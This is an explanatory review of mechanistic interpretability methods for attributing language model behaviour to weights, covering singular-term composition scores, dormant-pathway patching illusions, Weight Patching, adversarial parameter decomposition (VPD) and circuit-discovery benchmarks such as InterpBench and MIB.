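The term in head 11.7 is stronger and just as readable, but it writes almost the same amount on both kinds of prompt. It therefore can't help the model choose between the pronouns, and the search discarded it.

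The researchers then replaced the activations of the selected terms with their averages on prompts of the opposite gender. They added the resulting change to the final residual stream, so the experiment measures only the terms' direct effects on the output. They also repeated the experiment with the change scaled by various factors.

| Size of the change | "He" predictions that became "she" | "She" predictions that became "he" |
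|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| Doubled | 100% | 67.0% |
| Multiplied by five | 100% | 100% |

The unamplified swap is good evidence that these terms help the model produce "he". For "she", the swap reduced the average logit difference from 2.84 to 1.01 but rarely changed the answer, so other parts of the network must contribute much of the preference. The paper's claim that interventions reverse pronouns perfectly is true only after amplification. Amplified swaps are weaker evidence, because adding enough of any direction that favours one pronoun will eventually change the answer, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

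The paper acknowledges that it hasn't fully established each direction's causal role. It also analyses each matrix separately, so it could miss behaviour that depends on several components working together.

### Signals between heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, used singular terms to study how one attention head communicates with another. They started from a composition score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed:

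composition score = ‖R W_OV‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W_OV‖)

W_OV belongs to the earlier head, and R is the matrix through which the later head reads the residual stream. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A high score means the later head is sensitive to what the earlier one can write.

For whole heads in GPT-2 small, the scores were mostly noise. Pairs of heads known to interact in the indirect-object circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The signal became much clearer when the researchers scored each singular term of the earlier head separately. For a single term, the strength cancels out and the score becomes:

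‖Ru‖ / ‖R‖

If R has rows (2, 2) and (1, −1), a term that writes along (1, 1) scores 0.89, and one that writes along (1, −1) scores 0.45. One of the 64 terms in S-inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for its connection to name mover head 9.9.

Merullo and colleagues tested these connections by setting single singular values to zero and measuring how much more attention the name mover gave to "Mary", the correct answer, than to the first "John". Removing the highest-scoring term from one S-inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, though the effect was small for head 7.3. The difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept only the highest-scoring term in each of the four heads, and to 0.04 when they kept only the strongest term in each. The highest-scoring terms therefore carried nearly half of the signal, even though they looked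 weak.

They also replaced a head's entire output with multiples of one term's output direction. Moving one way turned the name mover's attention away from the first name in the sentence, and moving the other way turned it away from the second, regardless of which name was correct. The term therefore carries information about a name's position, as Wang and colleagues had concluded about these heads. Random heads and unrelated terms did not have the same effect.

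The same terms also affect performance on a task with longer lists, in which a prompt names several objects and then repeats all but one, and the model has to supply the missing object. Setting three S-inhibition terms according to the position of the correct object raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects. With eight objects, the same intervention brought accuracy to about 51 per cent, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. Because the experimenters supplied the correct position, this shows that the terms can control which object the model chooses, but not that the model had already worked out the answer.

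The method didn't find a clear channel everywhere, since no single term stood out in the connection from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads. The query and key scores also can't be calculated the same way for models with rotary position embeddings, which change how queries and keys combine depending on the distance between tokens.

Like virtual weights, a composition score can't show whether the model uses a connection on a given prompt. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), Franco and Crovella address this by decomposing attention matrices and identifying the terms that matter for particular inputs. In the earlier QK example, the whole score came from the weaker term, but it would come from the stronger one if the attending vector were (1, 0) instead of (0, 1). Franco and Crovella found that the relevant terms depend on the input, and used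 them to trace the indirect-object circuit through all the heads and layers of GPT-2 small.

### Sparse factors

Even a single singular term usually connects to every input and output dimension, so a circuit with few terms can still contain many connections. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead approximated a weight matrix by the product of two matrices, A and B, that consist mostly of zeros. Writing activations as rows, their method minimises:

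average of ‖hW − hAB‖²

Here h is an activation from a small sample of text, and the researchers limit the total number of nonzero entries in A and B. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few dimensions, writes to a few others, and can be ablated like a singular term.

Yan and colleagues built a circuit by using gradients to estimate each unit's effect on a task, keeping the top units and setting the others to their average activations. Sufficiency is the share of the task score that remains. Necessity is how far the score falls when only the selected units are set to their averages. They measured circuit size mainly by active edges, which are the nonzero read and write weights of the selected units.

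The researchers compared their method with transcoders and VPD on one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small. Transcoders are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with sparsely active features. VPD learns parameter subcomponents and a rule for when each is active. On all four tasks, the sparse factors reached the same levels of sufficiency and necessity with substantially fewer active edges. They also needed less than 1 per cent as much data to match the other methods' accuracy in predicting text. Tests on larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, gave similar results. The original version of VPD did not imitate the model closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so the researchers used a modified version.

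Plain SVD served as a control rather than a main baseline. It reproduces the matrix exactly, but it needed more active edges than the sparse factors to reach the same scores. An exact factorisation built from random perpendicular directions also needed more edges than the sparse factors.

Counting edges strongly favours sparse factors. The GPT-2 matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so one singular term can have 3,840 edges. At the 50 per cent sparsity used for the main comparison, the whole sparse factorisation has about 1.18 million edges, about as many as 307 singular terms. The control shows that sparsity makes circuits smaller by this measure, but it does not show that sparse units are closer to the network's own mechanisms.

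The approximation also becomes less accurate as it covers more of the network. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small gave a loss of 3.90. Training the nonzero weights on more text reduced it to 3.44, about the same as a sparse model trained from scratch (3.45). Tests of sufficiency and necessity describe the replacement, so they apply to the original model only as far as the replacement matches it.

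### A dormant pathway

Patching a direction can change the output by a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

- hidden units = (x, 0, x)
- output = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit)

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third contributes to the output.

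Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in activations from a run on the input 5. Replacing the first two units changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. If the researcher instead patches only along the direction (1, 1, 0), which lies in the plane of those two units, their sum changes from 1 to 5 and their difference stays at 1. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5.

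The patch uses variation in the first unit to activate the second, which makes the network behave exactly as if the input were 5. A researcher might conclude that the direction carries the input to the output, although neither of its units normally does so.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task. They used gradient descent to look for directions that would make the model favour the wrong name when patched from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. They searched separately in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to the known circuit, and in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later weights map to zero, and repeated the patch.

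| What was patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, unread part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, unread part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. The residual-stream direction passed both checks, because patching the whole stream also worked and removing the unread part made little difference. The MLP direction failed both. An effective MLP direction existed even after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random ones, so finding one reveals little about what the layer learned.

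They expect this problem to be common. In GPT-2 small, at least three quarters of the dimensions of an MLP layer's neuron activations have no effect on the layer's output. A search therefore has many ways to combine variation in those dimensions with a direction that can change the output.

Dormant pathways could also explain why Hase and colleagues found that ROME can edit a fact in layers where causal tracing shows little effect. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with interventions on single directions. Removing the unread part of those directions reduced the rewrite scores to below 0.001, so an edit can succeed by opening a dormant pathway.

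### Are singular directions safe from this?

Singular directions avoid one cause of the problem. If a term's strength is above zero, its input direction is at right angles to every direction the matrix maps to zero. The learned direction drew on a part of the MLP layer's activations that the matrix doesn't read, and patching a singular term can't do that.

But a patch can still change one term without changing another that normally cancels it. For the inputs (3, 1) and (6, 2), the earlier matrix W gives (8, 2) and (16, 4). Suppose the next component calculates the first output minus four times the second. The result is zero for both inputs, so patching the whole output of W has no effect. Patching only the stronger term from (6, 2) into (3, 1) gives (16, 2), which changes the result to 8. Each term may contain useful information, but together they contribute nothing to the behaviour on these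 inputs.

Merullo and colleagues tested their S-inhibition terms with this warning in mind. Patching the terms reduced the logit difference by 97.5 per cent and changed 35 per cent of answers to the wrong name. These effects are much larger than those of the MLP direction in the table, but a large effect doesn't rule out a dormant pathway. There is less reason to suspect one because they chose the terms from the weights, without searching for whatever changed the output, and because removing single terms from the intact network also weakened the signal.

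### A dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call such misleading directions an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject this description in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the patches reveal how a network really represents information across many units, and that the proposed test can rule out good explanations.

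Their example is the third unit of the toy network, the direction that is supposed to be faithful. Patching it from 5 into 1 gives an output of 5. The part of this direction that the output weights read is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that part alone gives only 1.8. The test would therefore classify the faithful direction as an illusion. The misleading direction does better, with 2.6 on the same calculation.

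This result depends on the length of the remaining direction. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length one, as the original code did, would make the discrepancy larger. But if we rescale it and patch in the usual way, the output is 5 for both directions. The toy network has only one output, so the readable part of any direction points the same way, and the test can't distinguish between directions. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small outputs 768 numbers, so the toy network is a poor guide to how the test performs on that model.

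They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Intervening on the MLP direction changed at most 4.2 per cent of answers, although the model gets the task right 91.6 per cent of the time, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components share the signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the logit difference is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

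Part of the disagreement is about which units an explanation should use. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's hidden units can make the misleading direction look like the faithful one. They also can't rule out that the MLP layer contains two real signals that cancel each other out. Their case relies on treating heads and MLP layers as meaningful parts.

The experiment with random weights matters more than the name when attributing behaviour to parameters. If a search can find an effective direction regardless of the layer's weights, finding one doesn't show that training put the behaviour in those weights.

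### Checks on a patched direction

A researcher can make several checks before crediting a direction with a behaviour:

- **Patch the whole component.** If this has no effect but patching one direction does, the patch may have opened a dormant pathway or broken up a cancellation.
- **Remove the part that later weights can't read.** A large fall in the effect is a warning sign, although Wu and colleagues' example shows that it isn't proof.
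- **Compare the patched activations with normal ones.** In the toy network, the patch sets the second unit to 2, a value it never takes on any input. Amplified pronoun swaps carry the same risk.
- **Find what writes to the direction and what reads it.** Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because all earlier signals at that position must pass through it. They confirmed that the S-inhibition heads write to their residual-stream direction.
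- **Repeat the search with random weights.** If it still succeeds, the search itself may be producing the result.

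## Can parameters be ablated or swapped directly?

Patching a component's activation can restore a behaviour even if that component's weights did not produce it. To attribute behaviour to parameters, researchers can instead intervene on the weights. Sun and colleagues copy weights from one model into another, a method they call Weight Patching. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, use a trained method to split one model's weights into pieces, then test which pieces the model needs for each input.

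### Copying activations and copying weights

Suppose two models have the same design. Each multiplies its input by w₁ and then multiplies the result by w₂. The base model has w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, and further training turns it into a specialised model with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. For the input 3, the base model outputs 0 and the specialised model outputs 6. An experimenter can copy one item at a time into the base model:

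| Copied from the specialised model | Output of the base model |
|---|---|
| Activation after w₁ | 6 |
| Activation after w₂ | 6 |
| Weight w₁ | 6 |
| Weight w₂ | 0 |

Training changed only w₁, so w₂ is the same in both models. Copying the activation after w₂ still restores the whole behaviour, whereas copying weights identifies w₁.

Sun and colleagues used this approach to study instruction following. Their tasks came from IFEval, a test made of instructions that a program can check, such as answering entirely in capital letters or without commas. These instructions affect a whole answer, so the probability of a single token is a poor measure of success. The researchers instead measured whether the model had formed an internal representation of the instruction:

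1. Run the specialised model on prompts with the instruction and on the same prompts without it. The average difference between the residual streams, at a chosen layer and position, gives a direction for the instruction.
2. Run both models on a prompt with the instruction, and measure how closely the residual stream at that point aligns with the direction.
3. Copy the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron into the base model, and measure the alignment again.

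The score for a component is:

restored share = (alignment after the swap − base alignment) / (specialised alignment − base alignment)

If the alignment is 0.2 in the base model, 0.8 in the specialised model and 0.35 after the swap, the component restores 25 per cent of the difference. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also copied each component's activation from the specialised model into the base model on the same prompt.

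The main experiments covered six tasks and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. On the capital-letters task in the smallest model, copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed mainly to neurons in the early layers, with little overlap between the two sets of components.

Ablating a few of those heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Ablating the early neurons reduced performance even more, and restoring them recovered much more of it. The heads therefore seem necessary for passing the instruction on, while the neurons come closer to sufficient for creating its representation.

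Sun and colleagues also estimated which neurons feed into each of the 20 highest-ranked heads. On average, Weight Patching had also found about 35 per cent of these neurons. This fits the idea that early neurons feed the heads, but both lists depend on the same weight differences and instruction direction, so some of the overlap comes from how the lists were made.

Another test copied the weights of each method's top 5 per cent of heads and neurons into the base model. The model gained much of the instruction-following ability it had lacked, and the components found by Weight Patching always did better. This advantage is partly to be expected, because Weight Patching ranks components by the effect of copying their weights, which is also what the test measures.

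The researchers also checked their gradient estimates against exact swaps. The table compares the 1,000 neurons that each method ranked highest.

| Model | Neurons in both lists | Time for exact swaps | Time for estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 49% | 20.4 days | 28 seconds |

The estimates make the search practical, but in the two larger models they miss about half of the neurons that exact swaps would find. Sun and colleagues recommend using the estimates to screen neurons, then running exact swaps on the leading candidates.

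### What a pair of models can't show

Weight Patching can attribute behaviour only to parameters that differ between two models. Suppose the base model had w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, and training changed only w₂, to 1. Copying the trained w₂ into the base model would restore the whole behaviour, while copying w₁ would do nothing, even though w₁ does the doubling in both models. If instruction tuning mostly switches on abilities that a base model already has, Weight Patching will identify the parameters that switch them on but miss the ones that implement them.

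It also can't explain a behaviour that both models share. If both answer that the Colosseum is in Rome, for example, there is no missing behaviour for a swap to restore. A researcher who has only one version of a model can't use the method.

The choice of units also affects what a swap can detect. For attention heads, Sun and colleagues copied only the query and output weights, because in some models several heads share their keys and values. Their swaps could therefore miss a change in the value weights. They also scored components one at a time, but found that the early neurons worked collectively. Ablating a fairly small set caused a sudden collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Swapping neurons individually could therefore miss those that contribute only in combination.

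The researchers studied only six IFEval tasks because the instruction directions for the rest were too weak to use. They also used the scores to decide how to merge several specialised models, and their merged models had the best average performance in three of four combinations. But a successful merge, like a successful ROME edit, doesn't show where a behaviour came from.

### Splitting one model into removable pieces

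Parameter decomposition needs only one model. It learns rank-one pieces of the weight matrices, called parameter subcomponents. The aim is for each input to need only a few of them, so that the rest can be removed, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.

SVD also splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, but chooses them differently:

| | Parameter decomposition | SVD |
|---|---|---|
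| Sum of the pieces | Close to the original matrix, with a remainder that makes up the difference | Exactly the original matrix |
| Angles between pieces | Unrestricted | Right angles |
| Number of pieces | Can exceed the matrix's rank | At most the rank |
| Importance of a piece | Depends on whether the current input needs it | Ranked by strength, whatever the input |

Because the method doesn't require its pieces to be at right angles, it can represent features in superposition, which SVD mixes together. It also measures a piece's importance by its effect on the output, which depends on the rest of the network. A strong piece therefore doesn't count as important on a given input if later layers don't use what it writes.

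The phrase "in any combination" makes the requirement strict. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that only removes all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once would count both as unimportant. Removing just one changes the logit by 5, so the stricter test counts both as important.

Without this requirement, a decomposition could be a lookup table, with a separate subcomponent invented to reproduce the model's output on each text in the dataset. Switching off all the others for each text would give a perfect reconstruction, but it would not explain how the model works. If the other subcomponents may be on or off in any combination, they interfere with the output and the decomposition fails.

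### From attributions to an adversary

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the first of the method's three versions, appeared in January 2025. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, it learns components that can span the whole network and must add up to the original parameters. It scores each component's contribution, keeps a preset number of the highest-scoring components across a batch of inputs, and trains the components so that those few are enough to reproduce the network's output. Each component takes as much memory as the original model, which makes the method impractical for large networks.

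Stochastic parameter decomposition, from June 2025, replaced these components with rank-one subcomponents of single matrices. It also trains a second network to predict how important each subcomponent is on each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary), so researchers no longer have to fix the number in advance. During training, the method sets each subcomponent's strength to:

strength = importance + (1 − importance) × r

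Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0.3 can have any strength from 0.3 to 1. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predicted importances so that the output stays close to the original despite these random changes.

Random changes rarely produce the most damaging combination. When the Goodfire researchers tried to apply the method to language models, they found that an adversary could choose strengths that made the reconstruction worse than random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026) presents their adversarial version, VPD. It keeps the random test and adds an adversary that uses gradients to find the values of r that push the output furthest from the original, measured by KL divergence. Training then makes the decomposition more resistant to those values.

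VPD also adds a penalty to stop one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. For a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens of a batch, the penalty is proportional to:

n × log₂(1 + n)

One subcomponent that is important on eight tokens has a penalty of about 25.4. Splitting it into two that are important on four tokens each reduces the total penalty to about 18.6, so training encourages the split. The researchers say they are not confident that this penalty is the best way to make subcomponents simple.

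### Decomposing a 67-million-parameter model

The Goodfire researchers trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices. They left out the embedding and unembedding matrices, which contain more than half the parameters. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were in use at the end of training, and on average about 205 were important at any one token position. The decomposition therefore used fewer pieces than an SVD of the same matrices, which would have up to 18,432 terms.

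The table shows how well the model predicts text when the researchers keep different sets of subcomponents and leave out the rest. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model predicted text equally well.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random strengths as in training | 2.84 | 26.9% |
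| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents add up to something very close to the original model. But keeping only the important ones gives a model no better than the original was after about 12 per cent of its training. Leaving the supposedly unimportant subcomponents partly on, at random strengths, lowers the loss. Nothing else changes, so together they must still contribute to the model's predictions.

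An adversary that searches for harmful strengths can do far more damage. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80, and 25.3 after 160. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. The adversary can therefore make the model assign high probability to wrong tokens by changing only parameters that the decomposition labels unimportant.

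The decomposition reveals structure that a search over whole attention heads could miss. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent were active on nearly every token, and together they directed attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. When the researchers ablated the query subcomponents one at a time, only removing this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. A circuit that treats each head as a unit would split this behaviour across several nodes.

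### Redirecting a subcomponent by hand

Each subcomponent reads one input direction and writes one output direction, so a researcher can change what it writes without changing when it responds. For example, redirecting the weaker singular term of the earlier matrix W, with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1), from the second output to the first gives a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 0). The input (3, 1) now produces (10, 0) instead of (8, 2), but the input (1, 1), which doesn't activate the term, still produces (4, 0).

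The Goodfire researchers made the same kind of edit to a subcomponent that responds to punctuation at the start of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its output direction with the direction for the letter "o" so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. Linking every colon to "o" would not work, because the edit has to apply only when the punctuation begins an emoticon.

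The edit raised the probability of "o" in the intended places. The researchers compared its side effects with those of LoRA, which learned the same change from examples. A LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did but disturbed the rest of the dataset more. A LoRA trained on 947 examples did better on both measures.

This experiment is more direct evidence about parameters than a readable list of words, because the researchers predicted the effect of changing a particular subcomponent and then observed it. But they describe the example as cherry-picked. They chose it because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons. Redirecting the output also replaces whatever the subcomponent wrote before, so the experiment is better evidence of when the subcomponent responds than of what it originally contributed.

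### Who lost her crown?

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also argues that searching for circuits without adversarial testing can produce a small, readable circuit that misrepresents the model, and that this probably affects much of the research on circuits.

The main example is the prompt "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for a small set of subcomponents that gives "her" a high probability, once with an adversary and once without. They then tested both sets in three ways:

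| Set | Strengths equal to importances | Random strengths | Adversarial strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 subcomponents, found with an adversary | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents, found without one | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two pathways. One carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through an attention layer, and the other responds to the verb "lost" by favouring a pronoun. The six subcomponents also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". Removing one of them from the original model changes the model's top prediction to "his".

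The small set is therefore sufficient for the answer, but other subcomponents matter too. The researchers suggest that the set fails against an adversary because it omits subcomponents that suppress other possible answers. Testing with random strengths did not reveal this problem, so any method that tests an explanation with random changes could miss similar problems, including causal scrubbing, which uses random swaps.

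The experiment does not separate the effect of the adversary from the effect of the search's goal. Both searches rewarded a high probability for "her", rather than a match with the original 0.586. As a result, both sets are more confident than the model, and without an adversary the larger set is further from the original probability than the smaller one. ACDC and *Beyond Components* instead look for circuits with low KL divergence from the original predictions, a goal that would penalise this overconfidence. Their circuits might still fail against an adversary, but the princess example doesn't test that.

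Failure against an adversary may also occur because the adversary can set each unimportant subcomponent to its own strength, and some combinations may produce activations that the model never encounters. Later components could then malfunction, as they can after zero ablation, and change the output even if the missing subcomponents don't normally help with the answer.

A second prompt supports the researchers' claim better. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of attention subcomponents at the position of "v" from the original model reduced this to 0.015, so the group matters. When the researchers removed the same group from the circuit they had found for this prompt, the probability stayed close to 1 with all the unimportant subcomponents off, but fell to 0.021 with an adversary. Only the adversarial test agreed with the ablation of the original model.

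Adversarial ablation has exposed a real flaw in tests that switch off everything outside a circuit at once. The evidence that most published circuits are unfaithful is much weaker, because it comes from a few prompts in one small model and doesn't include the circuits themselves.

### How much robustness is enough?

The main reason to demand robustness is that it lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the network's behaviour on a prompt about brackets, and another explains its behaviour on a prompt about pronouns. If unimportant subcomponents can be on or off in any combination, a model that contains both sets should handle both prompts. Researchers could then build an account of the whole network from many small explanations, which they couldn't do if the sets interfered with each other.

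Complete robustness would be too strict a requirement, because subcomponents in superposition always interfere a little. Suppose 1,000 unused subcomponents each affect a logit, half by 0.01 and half by −0.01, so that their effects cancel. Removing each one with a probability of one half typically moves the logit by about 0.16. An adversary that removes all the negative ones moves it by 5, which could change the answer. Calling all 1,000 subcomponents important because of this would be misleading.

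The researchers limit the problem by making the adversary use the same choices for every text in an evaluation batch. The adversary can then exploit a general fault in the decomposition, but it can't easily adjust its choices to the chance interference in a single text. The researchers say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to require. They suggest that a decomposition is robust enough if the ablations people actually carry out are unlikely to break it on the inputs they care about.

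This standard works well for editing. Someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology can make the edit and check that its other behaviour survives. The standard gives less support to a claim that only a certain set of parameters produces a behaviour. Such a claim covers combinations that nobody has tried, and the published decomposition gives very different results after 20 steps of adversarial search than after 160. A report of robustness therefore needs to state how long the adversary searched and whether it had to use the same choices for every text.

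### Cost, scale and independent tests

The amount of computation VPD needs is a serious obstacle. The training settings in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* imply that it processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the original model saw in training. Each step also required several runs of the model to update the adversary, and the network that predicts importance was more than twice as wide as the model itself. The paper suggests saving computation by decomposing a model on a narrow set of data, but this would give up the aim of covering all the model's behaviour. Researchers can reuse a full decomposition in many investigations, whereas they have to repeat a circuit search for each task.

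The Goodfire researchers describe their model as small and expect that larger ones will need better adversaries and better predictions of importance. VPD is still a considerable advance on its predecessors, which researchers had applied mostly to toy models and, in one case, to a single layer of GPT-2 small. But success on a four-layer model doesn't show that VPD can find every important parameter in a model with dozens of layers.

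The method also assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. If a behaviour depends on many small contributions, the penalties on importance will push the decomposition to omit some of them. However, VPD can represent a mechanism that is always active, as it did with attention to recent tokens. The number of subcomponents in use also stayed about the same when the researchers allowed for half, twice or four times as many, which suggests that the number reflects something about the model. The average of 205 per token is less certain, because it depends on how strongly the researchers penalised importance, and keeping only those subcomponents raised the loss.

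A further weakness is that VPD's developers also ran most of its tests. In their comparison with transcoders, VPD reproduced the model's predictions better for the same number of active pieces, but the transcoders had trained on 500 million tokens, about one twenty-sixth as many as VPD. VPD's clear lead disappeared when the researchers trained the methods towards similar goals, although VPD did better when the test differed from the training goal. They measured the subcomponents' interpretability by having a language model pick the odd one out in a set of examples. On this test, VPD matched the better transcoders only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

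Yan and colleagues provide some outside evidence. Their comparison favoured sparse factors over VPD, but they developed sparse factors themselves, and counting edges gives that method an advantage.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, recommends a check that would suit parameter decomposition. Researchers run a method several times with different random seeds, then calculate the average similarity between the parts that each pair of runs finds. SVD would pass easily because it has no random starting point, but a learned decomposition might not. The Goodfire researchers trained five versions of theirs with different seeds to make this kind of comparison, and they have released their code so other groups can repeat it on their own models.

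## Do the methods recover the same mechanism?

Two methods can each pass their own tests and still attribute the same behaviour to different parts of a network. In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true mechanism well enough to decide between them. Researchers have therefore built small networks whose algorithms they know in advance, and have scored many methods on one shared set of models and tasks.

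### Networks with a known algorithm

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, released 86 small transformers with known circuits. Nearly all of them follow short programs, such as one that labels each word in a text as rare, common or frequent. A tool called Tracr can compile such a program directly into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, which makes the network very unlike a trained one. The researchers instead trained new networks to follow the programs:

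1. Pair each step of the program with an attention head or MLP layer in the new network.
2. Patch a paired component with its value on another input, make the same change in the program, and train the network to match the program's output.
3. Patch an unpaired component, and train the network to keep its output unchanged.

Without the third step, components outside the intended circuit can end up doing part of the work.

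Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on 16 of these networks. The methods were ACDC, edge attribution patching with and without integrated gradients, and two forms of subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components, or which edges, to keep. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. If a method gives two true edges 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1, it ranks the true edge higher in three of the four true-false pairs and scores 0.75.

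The table compares each method with ACDC. The middle column gives the chance that ACDC scores higher when each method runs on a randomly drawn network, with ties counting as half.

| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 56% | 0.10 |
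| Subnetwork probing on edges | 54% | 0.03 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients make attribution patching as good as ACDC on these tasks. They tested only sixteen networks, which is too few to establish this, although any difference is probably small. Plain attribution patching did badly, perhaps because the researchers had trained the networks to perfect accuracy, which left very small gradients.

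These networks are an easy test in some ways, because each performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition. The known circuits also consist of whole heads and MLP layers, so the benchmark can't test whether a method finds the right weights inside them.

### Shared tasks in language models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect-object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. In the circuit part of the benchmark, each method ranks a model's edges. The benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and gives each edge outside the circuit its value on a paired prompt with different content.

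For a circuit C, the faithfulness score is:

f = (logit difference of C − logit difference of the empty circuit) / (logit difference of the full model − logit difference of the empty circuit)

The logit difference is the logit of the original prompt's right answer minus the logit of the paired prompt's right answer. If it is 4 for the full model, −4 when every edge carries the paired prompt's values, and 2 for the circuit, then f is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75.

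Mueller and colleagues summarise f over all the sizes in two ways:

- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR)** is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better, so it rewards circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does.
- **Circuit-model distance (CMD)** is the area between that curve and 1. Zero is best, so it penalises circuits that exceed the model as well as those that fall short.

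If f were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD would be 0.5. Circuits with less than 10 per cent of the edges have little influence on either measure, because they cover only a tenth of the horizontal axis. A ranking that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model gets a CMD of about 0.75, the same as random rankings scored.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients had the best average results in the original comparison. In late 2025, three teams entered eight more methods in a competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The table gives some results for the indirect-object task on prompts that the entrants could not see.

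| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Selection that drops edges with inconsistent effects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |

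Averaging four methods did best on CPR, and dropping inconsistent edges did best on CMD. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the measure.

The choice of measure also seems to change the circuit that a single method returns. A CMD of 0.03 means that f stays within 0.03 of 1 on average, so the same circuits could not have a CPR above 1.03. The CPR of 2.43 must come from other circuits, probably because the method selects edges differently for each measure. A researcher who uses such a method to find the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 will get different circuits for different purposes.

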